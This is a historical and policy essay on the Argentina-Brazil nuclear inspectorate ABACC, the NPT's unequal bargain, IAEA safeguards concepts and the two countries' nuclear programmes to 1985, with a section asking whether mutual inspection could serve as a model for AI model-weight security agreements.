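# Mutual nuclear inspection between Argentina and Brazil, and whether AI security agreements could copy it

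## Unequal treaties, nuclear safeguards and the question for AI

Argentina and Brazil jointly run a nuclear inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which they created under a treaty signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. Its mission, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, is to verify that both countries use all their nuclear materials and facilities exclusively for peaceful purposes. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and they had carried out more than 3,000 inspections by 2018, according to NTI, a US non-profit that tracks arms treaties. Such bodies are rare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear material worldwide, defines this kind of regional authority in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) and gives ABACC and Euratom as its two examples. Six European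 states founded Euratom in 1957, along with a common nuclear market. ABACC had a less likely start, because its two members were rivals and both had refused to join the treaty under which most other states accept nuclear inspection.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of state

That treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it does later. India, for example, exploded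 its first device in 1974, so it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots Unfairness in Nuclear Weapons Possession* suggests that the arrangement may be unique in history in combining a general legal norm against the spread of a weapon with acceptance that some powers have it.

The non-nuclear-weapon states promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", which rules out even an explosive meant for digging a canal. They also agreed to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states promised not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else build them, but the treaty does not require them to accept inspectors.

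In return, the states without nuclear weapons received two promises. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline and creates no body to check progress. Under Article X, the parties were to decide after 25 years how long the treaty would last, and in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An amendment needs a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of them can block it.

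### The charge of discrimination

*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) makes the complaint sharply. Jaswant Singh was advising India's prime minister on defence and foreign affairs, and India had tested five nuclear devices that May. Singh asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five recognised nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence would fail in South Asia if it worked in the West. The five kept modernising their arsenals while telling others to do without. In Singh's view, the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made things worse because it legitimised those arsenals indefinitely. George Perkovich, in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Forum #20*, noted that Indian officials had used the word "apartheid" to describe the non-proliferation regime since the late 1960s, and argued that perceived unfairness has political force whether or not outsiders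 find it justified.

Singh's argument is easy to discount because he was defending a bomb programme, but Tannenwald points out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states with no interest in building a bomb regularly make the same complaint. This is a good answer to some critics of arms control, who see talk of justice as a cynical cover for decisions that governments make on hard security grounds.

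Tannenwald's version is also more careful than Singh's. Tannenwald accepts that international rules can treat states differently if there is a principled basis for doing so. In the NPT that basis was disarmament. The nuclear powers would reduce their arsenals while other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. If the nuclear powers stop disarming, the only basis left is the interest of five powerful countries. Enforcement also applies only to proliferation. The IAEA looks for it, and the Security Council, where the same five countries hold permanent seats, can punish it. No comparable institution monitors disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one. Allies of a nuclear power have its protection, but other states have to rely on law and norms. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, impose the same ban on every party.

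The disarmament half of the bargain was going badly in 2026. That May, the review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A major reason was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also describes the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove the draft's specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Afterwards, a group of six countries, including Brazil, complained that it had expected more flexibility from the five.

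Defenders of the treaty can accept most of this and still think the rule is right, because their case rests on the danger of nuclear weapons spreading rather than on the bargain. Henry Sokolski, in FAS's *Fighting Proliferation*, traces this case to a resolution that Ireland put to the United Nations in 1958 out of concern about accidental nuclear war, or "catalytic" war, in which a smaller power's bomb draws larger ones into the fight. A country without nuclear weapons would suffer in such a war too, so it gains from limiting their spread even if it gets nothing in return for complying. Sokolski considers that gain worth having even if the safeguards are discriminatory. The Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* adds that the more states have the bomb, the harder it becomes to keep it from terrorists and criminal groups. Nye (2005), a former US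 assistant secretary of defence, drew the moral conclusion that because the added risk falls on everyone, sovereignty gives Iran or North Korea no right to impose it. He thought the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had duties as well, including reducing the role of nuclear weapons, but not disarming promptly where that would make the world less stable.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the have-nots get nothing out of the treaty. It is a weaker reply to a government that accepts the danger but objects to being inspected under a system that doesn't require the five to open their own plants, and whose terms any of the five can stop it from changing. ABACC addresses only the inspection part of that grievance. It changed who inspects the plants and made the duty to admit inspectors mutual between Argentina and Brazil, but it gave neither country a right to the bomb and did nothing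 about anyone else's arsenal.

### Why the same plants serve reactors and bombs

Nuclear inspection is intrusive because the technology's civilian and military uses cannot be cleanly separated. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that fissions readily enough to sustain a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and a plant that makes low-enriched uranium can also make highly enriched uranium. The IAEA classes uranium as low-enriched if it contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and ordinary power-reactor fuel is near the bottom of that range. Uranium at 20 per cent or above is highly enriched, and the IAEA treats it as usable in an explosive without further enrichment.

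Reprocessing is another route to weapons material. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel among highly radioactive fission products. A reprocessing plant separates out the plutonium. The operator can then blend it with uranium and burn it in a reactor as mixed-oxide fuel, or a government can use it in a weapon.

A government that builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant can truthfully call it civilian and still be much closer to a bomb. Arms controllers therefore want few such plants, which makes the "inalienable right" in Article IV contentious. Tannenwald describes an emerging expectation that non-nuclear-weapon states will forgo enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for reliable supplies of fuel. To many of those states, it looks as if countries that already have the technology are shutting others out. When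 Cristina Kirchner, then Argentina's president, announced the reopening of a closed enrichment plant, she described it as the return of "a right that we should never have renounced".

### What inspectors count

Since the plants are legal, inspectors track the nuclear material. Safeguards are the records, measurements, seals, cameras and visits they use to check that none of it leaves peaceful use. For a state that has put all its material under safeguards, the IAEA defines diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone wanted one. A state might take a large amount at once or small amounts over many months. It might hide the loss with false records, dummy fuel assemblies, or material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

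The IAEA measures missing material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses in processing and is not the same as a critical mass. A second estimate, conversion time, is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a device.

| Material | One significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
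|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures refer to the uranium-235 alone. At 90 per cent enrichment, 25 kg of it is contained in about 28 kg of uranium, which one vehicle could easily carry. In reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, 75 kg is contained in nearly two tonnes of uranium.

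Detection is timely only if other governments can still act, so the IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on the time a diverter would need, shown in the last column. Separated plutonium requires much more frequent visits than low-enriched fuel. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has its conversion plants running and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Even so, the IAEA aims for credible assurance rather than certainty, and for a risk of early discovery high enough to deter a government from trying.

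### Listed plants or everything

Inspectors can count only the material they are allowed to see. The IAEA's model rules from before the NPT, INFCIRC/66, date from 1965, and its board extended them to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to conversion and fuel-fabrication plants in 1968. An agreement on this model names particular plants, equipment or material, often because they came from a foreign supplier, and safeguards apply only to those items. If a country imports a reactor under such an agreement and then builds an enrichment plant with its own technology and uranium, inspectors may visit the reactor but not the enrichment plant.

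INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's board approved in April 1971 for use with the NPT, covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. These comprehensive safeguards extend to material the state has failed to declare, but such material is harder to find. After discoveries of hidden activity in some states with comprehensive agreements, the board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider information and access. INFCIRC/153 also contains an exception that later becomes important for Brazil. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine, under an arrangement with the IAEA.

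Both models are still in use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists item-by-item agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which is in the NPT. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offers, under which each proposes civilian plants or material and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Tannenwald notes that inspectors see only a tiny fraction of these states' facilities.

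Until the 1990s, Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections only at listed plants. In July 1991, they agreed to let each other inspect all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, roughly the coverage the NPT would have required. Five months later they signed another agreement that added IAEA inspections, which took effect in March 1994. The two countries relied solely on each other's inspectors for only a short time, so their history is poor evidence about peer inspection without the support of a global body.

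### Model weights and the question for AI

A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the work and expense of training it. A weight security obligation is a duty on a state or a developer to protect model weights against theft to an agreed standard. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, finds that some proposals for securing weights borrow the logic of non-proliferation. The analogy is limited because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. There is also no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes the related point that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no equivalent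 way to measure what an AI model can do.

The political difficulty carries over better. On its face, a weight security obligation is less lopsided than the NPT because it binds whoever has models worth stealing, including the leading powers. But those powers would probably write the standard, and a state trying to catch up could well see foreign inspectors in its data centres as a way of keeping it behind. Hatz reports that critics already expect "club" arrangements among advanced states to deepen global stratification, as they say the nuclear regime has done. Hatz does not discuss ABACC as a precedent. The comparison with ABACC raises a narrower question than the usual one about an "IAEA for AI", which is whether a state that rejects a weight security obligation imposed from above would accept the same obligation if an equal did the checking and opened its own facilities in return.

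The answer depends partly on the dispute between Tannenwald and the sceptics. A fairer inspectorate would win over very few governments if their complaints about fairness are a cover for decisions made on other grounds, but changing the inspector might be enough to persuade them if the complaints are sincere. Argentina and Brazil made such complaints for more than two decades while building the plants that worried other countries.

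## 1967 to 1979: two rivals reject the treaty and compete

Brazil helped negotiate the NPT and then refused to sign it. It had a seat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft. Duarte (2017), in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*, recalls that the two superpowers rejected several amendments from Brazil and other non-aligned members. When they saw that the committee would not agree, they sent the text on their own authority to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it in June 1968. Argentina, which had no seat on the committee, held much the same view as Brazil and did not sign either.

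### What the two governments objected to

Brazil's first complaint was that only the non-nuclear countries were giving anything up. Its chief delegate told the other negotiators that nothing solid could rest on "the unilateral and disinterested renunciation of the non-nuclear countries" (Sette Camara, 1966, *Extracts from the Speech delivered by the Leader of the Brazilian Delegation*). Brazil thought the final text's promise of disarmament talks was far too weak. The Brazilian ambassador, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, said at the United Nations that the Geneva committee had worked quickly only once, when the aim was "disarming nations which were already disarmed" (United Nations, 1968, *First Committee, 1611th Meeting*). Castro also objected to the treaty's initial term of 25 years, which implied that the world would still be divided into nuclear and non-nuclear nations in 1993. The Argentine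 ambassador Julio César Carasales later used almost the same phrase, "disarmament of the disarmed", as the title of a book (Dunlap, 2017, *Parallel Power Play*).

The American delegate, William Foster, replied to Castro at the same meeting. Foster agreed that the treaty should be fair to all states and thought it would be, since they would all gain from limiting the spread of weapons and sharing civilian technology.

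The second complaint was about sharing technology. Castro told the meeting that Brazil would give up nuclear weapons but not "the benefits of science, progress and technology". Argentina's delegate, Ruda, had complained in May 1968 that the draft closed a whole line of research, on explosions for peaceful purposes, to non-nuclear states. Ruda's speech is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Compilation of Comments on the Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1968).

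Brazil's leaders said some of the same things in private. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Fortieth Session of the Brazilian National Security Council* (1967) record a meeting on 4 October at which President Artur da Costa e Silva put a draft nuclear policy to ministers and military chiefs. The foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, complained that the nuclear powers meant to rent out explosives and stop Brazil from making its own, so the grievance was not just meant for foreign audiences. But several ministers wanted to drop the words "for peaceful purposes" from the policy. The army minister thought Brazil should not limit itself in advance. The minister of mines and energy wanted more stress on peaceful uses, because a reader of the draft might wrongly deduce that "Brazil is preparing for the bomb". Costa e Silva said that Brazil was already bound by agreements,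 and left the wording open.

Ernesto Geisel, president from 1974 to 1979, was blunter. He thought Brazil needed the technology for peaceful nuclear explosions, which would also let it develop a weapon if necessary, according to a declassified minute reported by MercoPress (2013). That did not amount to a decision to build one. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that officers who favoured a future weapons programme never gained significant political support. Wrobel, in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, concludes that Brazil's main motive was peaceful, although its programme had a military dimension. Brazil seems to have had a sincere grievance against the treaty while also wanting to keep the weapons option that rejecting it protected. Argentina's motives are harder to check, because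 its foreign ministry was still restricting access to sensitive nuclear files when Dunlap did the research.

### Tlatelolco and the peaceful explosion

Both governments preferred a regional treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967 and was meant to keep Latin America free of nuclear weapons. Every member makes the same promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and not to test, make or acquire nuclear weapons. In a separate protocol, the nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. Magalhães Pinto said the non-nuclear states had to get such a promise in return for what they were giving up.

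Argentina and Brazil also won a clause on peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear charges to dig canals or extract oil from shale, and Brazil talked of joining up its river basins. According to Mallea's *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*, the two countries cared mainly about the principle that if the nuclear powers could develop this technology as a peaceful use, so could everyone else. Article 18 of Tlatelolco allows members to carry out peaceful explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", as long as they respect the rest of the treaty.

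The rest of the treaty, however, bans nuclear weapons. Article 5 defines a weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. A nuclear charge for digging a canal meets the first condition, and nobody could show how it would avoid meeting the second. Like a bomb, it needs uranium or plutonium and a way to bring that material together fast enough for a runaway chain reaction. An explosion that can move a hillside can also destroy a city. An inspector could watch a government bury one charge but could not stop it from loading the next one onto an aircraft. The device might be bulkier than a military warhead, but a government that had built and tested it would have solved most of the problems of making a bomb.

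Other delegations made this point in the 1968 debate. El Salvador's delegate said that the technology for peaceful explosives plainly allowed a country to build weapons. Canada's argued that the NPT could work only if every nuclear explosive counted as a weapon, and agreed with Mexico that Article 18 did not conflict with this. An Irish delegate suggested that Article 18 would take full effect if peaceful explosions could ever be distinguished from military ones. On this view, Argentina and Brazil had won a right to something that did not yet exist, but they interpreted the clause as a right they could use with existing technology.

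The NPT banned countries without nuclear weapons from carrying out peaceful nuclear explosions; only the nuclear powers could provide them, as a service to others. According to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Mexico's Alfonso García Robles reported that the Argentine and Brazilian representatives saw value in the treaty but would not support it with that ban. Their objection to the ban was the weakest part of their case. They were right that the rule was unequal, but an equal right to peaceful explosions would have given every country a legal route to the bomb.

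Tlatelolco did not bind Argentina or Brazil in these years. It would take full effect only after every state in the region had ratified it, the nuclear powers and the outside powers with territories in the region had ratified its protocols, and the members had concluded safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Any one of these governments could therefore delay it, and Cuba stayed out for decades. A state that did not want to wait could waive the conditions and be bound at once. Brazil signed in May 1967 and soon ratified, but did not waive them. Argentina signed the same year and did not ratify. Brazil's delay was deliberate. In May 1967 Costa e Silva had approved signing the treaty and then waiting for the conditions that "Brazil, Argentina and other countries" had imposed to be met. When Castro told the United Nations in 1968 that Brazil had renounced nuclear weapons by adhering to Tlatelolco,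 the treaty was not in force for Brazil, and it would not be until 1994.

### Two programmes and two kinds of dependence

The two countries chose different reactors. Argentina's used natural uranium, which needs no enrichment but sustains a chain reaction only with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons. Argentina used heavy water, which contains the heavier hydrogen isotope deuterium and absorbs very few neutrons. Brazil bought a reactor that used ordinary water, which absorbs more neutrons, so the reactor needed enriched fuel.

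| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the programme | One agency, the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA), founded in 1950 | The National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), research institutes, the armed forces and, from 1975, the state company Nuclebrás |
| First power reactor | Atucha I, 340 megawatts, from Siemens of West Germany; running by 1974 | Angra I, from Westinghouse of the United States; bought in 1971 and unfinished in 1979 |
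| Fuel and moderator | Natural uranium and heavy water | Enriched uranium and ordinary water |
| What it had to import | Heavy water | Enriched uranium |
| Plants sought in the 1970s | A second natural-uranium reactor, from Canada | Eight West German reactors, with enrichment and reprocessing technology |

Argentina's nuclear programme was ahead of Brazil's. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (2021), a later article by Dunlap, attributes much of this lead to steady management. The CNEA had only four heads while Argentina had sixteen presidents. Its engineers built their own research reactors, did the feasibility study for Atucha I themselves and insisted that local firms take part in the work. In Brazil, rival civilian and military groups pulled the programme in different directions, and in 1967–68 the military government ended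 a promising domestic effort in favour of an imported reactor.

Neither country's choice gave it the independence it wanted. Argentina's planners had chosen natural uranium because they thought enrichment "beyond the reach of countries like ours", but Atucha I needed more than 300 tonnes of heavy water from the United States and West Germany. Brazil was counting on the United States to keep selling it fuel.

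### The suppliers close ranks

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-designed reactor that used American heavy water. Critics of Article 18 had warned of this, and the explosion hurt the two South American programmes at once. Mario Báncora, who headed the CNEA's reactor division, complained that all the Indian bomb had done for Argentina was "complicate our lives terribly".

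The United States withdrew its fuel guarantee for Angra I. Canada unilaterally reopened its contracts for Argentina's second power reactor, including a technology transfer the two sides had already negotiated. The main exporting countries also began to co-ordinate their rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978, listed goods that suppliers should export only under safeguards and called for particular restraint over enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology. Each government applied the guidelines itself. Recipient countries had no part in writing them, which gave Argentina and Brazil another example of the inequality they complained about.

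Brazil had meanwhile found another supplier, West Germany. The agreement they signed in June 1975 covered eight power plants, according to Duarte, and they started building two of them. It also included a factory for heavy components, a pilot plant for making fuel, a small reprocessing plant and an enrichment process called the jet nozzle, which forces uranium gas around a tight curve so that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. West Germany wanted orders for its nuclear industry and a chance to make the jet nozzle commercially viable, while Brazil would get the whole fuel cycle, from ore to reprocessing.

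The deal would also give Brazil both routes to weapons material. It placed what West Germany supplied under IAEA safeguards, but American critics objected to Brazil having the technology at all. Jimmy Carter campaigned against the agreement in 1976, proposed in October that the United States block the sale of the reprocessing plant, and kept up the pressure as president. West Germany did not cancel the deal, but the programme fell badly behind schedule. Duarte attributes the delay to Brazil's shortage of money as well as to American opposition.

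In March 1978 Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. The law threatened the supply of enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors and Brazil's power stations. As Mallea describes it, the two governments had to either abandon a position they had defended for a decade or lose access to a market they needed. They refused the condition, and each secretly began developing its own enrichment technology. Veterans of both programmes later blamed Carter's policy for that decision. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the timing fits, since Argentina's enrichment project formally began in June 1978, three months after the law.

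### Itaipu and the rivalry

Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828, but each still treated the other as its most likely opponent in a war, and they competed for influence over their smaller neighbours. Their worst quarrel in the 1970s was over damming the Paraná River. In 1966, Brazil and Paraguay had agreed to explore building a large hydroelectric dam upstream of Argentina. They chose Itaipu, less than ten miles from the Argentine border, while Argentina planned its own dam a little way downstream at Corpus. The height of each dam affected the other. If Corpus held the water too high, the river would back up towards Itaipu, reducing the drop that powered its turbines.

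A summit between the two presidents in March 1972 failed to settle the dispute over the Itaipu dam, and by 1973 Argentine newspapers and politicians were campaigning openly against it. Brazil's economy was growing at nearly 10 per cent a year, and the dam came to stand for the fear that Brazil would dominate the continent. Geisel's government added to that fear by making agreements with Argentina's other neighbours.

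The quarrel eased for reasons that had little to do with nuclear energy. General Jorge Videla, who took power in Argentina in 1976, wanted to limit the country's losses over Itaipu, and from 1977 Argentina was in a dangerous dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel. João Figueiredo, who became Brazil's president in 1979, asked for a quick settlement. Argentina's former ambassador Oscar Camilión praised Figueiredo for seeing that good relations were "worth more than five meters more or less" of water. In October 1979, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement that set the river levels.

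### Nuclear officials who were already talking

There was certainly some nuclear competition between Argentina and Brazil, but their quarrel, military governments and lack of comprehensive safeguards do not by themselves show that they were in a nuclear race. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, then a Brazilian diplomat, recalled a feeling in the early 1970s that "Argentina had an edge", and Roberto Ornstein of the CNEA thought Brazil's deal with Germany was partly an attempt to catch up.

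But Argentine and Brazilian nuclear officials had been visiting each other since the 1960s. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission went to Argentina in December 1967 for the opening of the Ezeiza atomic centre, and an Argentine delegation toured Brazilian laboratories in March 1968. Brazil very probably gave that delegation the text now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as the *Draft Argentinian-Brazilian Agreement in the Field of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1968). Under this four-article draft, the two countries' commissions would spend ten years exchanging staff and information, using each other's equipment, facilities and raw materials, studying reactors together and co-ordinating their positions in international organisations. It included no inspections or promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the governments never signed it. Mallea argues that formal nuclear co-operation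 was impossible until they had settled their dispute over the Itaipu dam.

Dunlap uses declassified files to show that technical contacts continued through the worst of that dispute. In June 1974, a month after the Indian test, Jorge Cosentino, the director of Atucha I, showed a delegation from Brazil's Superior War College around the plant. He explained how much heavy water the plant used, told the visitors that safeguards covered its plutonium, and invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn any details they wanted. Similar visits followed. Dunlap concludes that engineers and agency officials started the co-operation and that diplomats and presidents took it up later.

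There is more evidence that Argentina offered to cooperate than that Brazil wanted to. When Argentina proposed a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1976, Brazilian officials turned it down. They were preoccupied with the German deal and doubted that Argentina would buy much from them. Notes by Paulo Nogueira Batista, the head of Nuclebrás, list the obstacles without mentioning either the Itaipu dam or the earlier technical contacts. Leaving out Itaipu counts against Mallea's view that the dam was the obstacle, and leaving out the contacts Dunlap found suggests that they did not yet matter much to senior officials.

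Still, neither government seems to have treated the other's reactors as a reason to build a nuclear weapon. In March 2012 former officials from both countries discussed the period in Rio de Janeiro, at a conference whose proceedings Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler edited as *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Retired officials may remember their own side as more trusting than it was, though the visits to Atucha I and Ezeiza are hard to reconcile with a secret arms race.

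Outside pressure also gave the two countries a shared interest. The Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves recalled that they were "sitting side by side on the defendants' bench". In early 1977 Camilión told the Brazilians that a nuclear agreement would strengthen both countries and help remove suspicion that they wanted a bomb. Argentina tried again in August 1979, when its ambassador, Héctor Subiza, proposed a draft. He reasoned that the slowdown in the German programme had left Brazilian technicians and installations underused, and that Argentina had been almost alone in supporting Brazil against American pressure. The Itaipu settlement followed two months later.

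## 1980 to 1990: from secret plants to presidential visits

With the Itaipu dispute settled, Figueiredo visited Argentina in May 1980, the first Brazilian head of state to do so since 1935. He and Videla, both generals, began the two countries' nuclear co-operation by signing their first agreement on it there, years before civilians governed either country. This agreement was separate from the dam treaty of October 1979, though Spektor conflates the two. Zaccato's *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* dates the first nuclear agreements to 1980.

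### Co-operation without inspection

Vice-Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, who headed Argentina's CNEA, had pushed his government hard for the deal. Ornstein, who ran the CNEA's international relations, recalled that Castro Madero expected American pressure to keep growing and other Western suppliers to follow. Castro Madero thought the only defence was to convince the world that neither country had a weapons programme, and that working together would help do that. Parts of both armies objected, but the two presidents overruled them.

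Ornstein gave this account at the 2012 Rio conference, the source of most of the first-hand testimony about the decade. Mallea and colleagues warn that the speakers tended to make the co-operation sound smoother than it appears in the diplomatic cables.

The practical results were modest. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, which Brazil repaid with a little extra as interest. A Brazilian company, Nuclep, made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's Atucha II reactor. Two other projects failed. Argentine geologists frankly told the Brazilians that Argentina's method of purifying uranium did not suit Brazil's ore. Argentina also sent metal tubes for Angra I's fuel, but nobody had consulted the reactor's operator, Furnas, which refused to test them.

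None of this let either country see the other's enrichment work, and the agreement created no right to inspect anything. Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, had already suggested mutual inspection outside the NPT when he visited both capitals in August 1977, as a way to calm suspicions in the United States. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea immediately. The Argentines were more interested, and they tried repeatedly in the following years to persuade Brazil.

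### Two secret programmes

Brazil's secret nuclear work, which Brazilians came to call the "parallel" programme, began in 1979. It consisted of several programmes, because the armed services had separate laboratories and budgets and competed for money. The army planned a graphite-moderated reactor but later auctioned off the graphite. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. Castro Neves, who dealt with nuclear matters at Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that it spent some of its enrichment money on decorating commanders' offices. The navy wanted a reactor for a submarine and worked on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier isotope moves outwards.

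Some of the money probably came from Iraq, which agreed to buy 80 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil and received 16. Brazil also paid China to enrich a small amount of uranium for its research reactors. Most of it came back enriched to 20 per cent uranium-235, but Castro Neves was almost sure that some was above 90 per cent. The Argentine officials at the conference said they had learned of Brazil's deal with China much later or not at all.

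Argentina's secret plant was at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. It used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through membranes that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each membrane separates the molecules very little, so the gas must pass through many in series, which takes a lot of electricity. Even Ornstein did not know about the plant at first. When American satellite photographs raised suspicions, the CNEA gave the US embassy's nuclear attaché a tour with everything camouflaged. The attaché learned nothing and, according to Ornstein, lost the post as a result. Ornstein said the secrecy was aimed at the United States, which might have stopped the project, not at Brazil.

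### Argentina breaks the news

On 18 November 1983, Argentina's outgoing military government announced that the country had enriched uranium. It had asked Raúl Alfonsín, who had just won the presidential election, whether he would rather make the announcement himself, but he left it to the generals. Adolfo Saracho, who soon took charge of nuclear affairs at the foreign ministry, explained that this let Alfonsín stay out of the matter without disowning the achievement.

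Argentina's outgoing president, Reynaldo Bignone, had written to Figueiredo before telling the United States or the public. The letter soon leaked to *Folha de São Paulo*, a Brazilian newspaper, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. Brazilian officials still appreciated the gesture. Argentina gave up almost nothing by making it, since the news was about to come out anyway. Argentina was also in effect admitting that it had hidden the plant from Brazil for five years, including when it signed the 1980 agreement.

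Brazil learned more from its own investigation. A diplomat at its embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it could not power enough compressors for large-scale enrichment. Castro Neves said this put Brazilian officials at ease. Their confidence came partly from a physical limit that Argentina could not easily disguise, and would have been justified only while the power supply stayed small.

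Brazil did not respond with a disclosure of its own. By then it had eight centrifuges running. One had earlier exploded when it reached its critical speed, and after that the engineers ran their tests behind sandbags. According to Mallea and colleagues, Argentina's announcement at first made Brazil's nuclear establishment redouble its efforts to enrich uranium.

### Why Brazil resisted mutual inspection

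Brazil's diplomats wanted some kind of agreement. Just before Alfonsín took office in December 1983, the Brazilian foreign minister, Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro, suggested that the two countries jointly renounce peaceful nuclear explosions, which both had defended for 16 years. An adviser, Roberto Abdenur, repeated the offer in 1984, presenting it as a personal idea so that the government could disown it. Argentina accepted, but Brazil's foreign ministry failed to win over the rest of its government and had to withdraw the proposal.

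In 1985 Argentina asked for much more when Alfonsín proposed a system of safeguards separate from the IAEA's, first for the region and then for the two countries alone. His foreign minister, Dante Caputo, put the idea to the new Brazilian foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, in May. Setúbal replied that the matter was sensitive and that his government would have to discuss it.

The request came at a bad time. Brazil's military had just handed power to civilians, but the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, fell ill before the inauguration and died. The vice-president, José Sarney, took over with no popular mandate and depended on the army's support.

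The main obstacle was Brazil's parallel programme, the plants it had built in secret. IAEA inspectors already visited the plants Brazil had built with foreign help, so Alfonsín's proposal would add access to the secret ones. A Brazilian government paper from April 1985 noted that this would go far beyond the joint declaration on explosions, and the agencies had not been able to agree even on that.

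Rivalry among Brazil's nuclear agencies also made inspections harder to arrange. According to Castro Neves, each agency favored safeguards for the others. The navy was happy for inspectors to visit the air force, and the air force was happy for them to visit the nuclear energy commission, CNEN. CNEN's president, Rex Nazaré Alves, wanted to settle who controlled what before any outsider came in, because one agency might use the inspections to weaken another.

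Brazilian diplomats also suspected that Argentina wanted to make its enrichment plant respectable and get back into the international nuclear market. Ornstein more or less agreed. Argentina wanted to reassure the world without accepting IAEA safeguards on its whole nuclear program, and an agreement with Brazil was the only way to do that. Argentina was acting in its own interest, but Brazil had the same problem and stood to gain in the same way.

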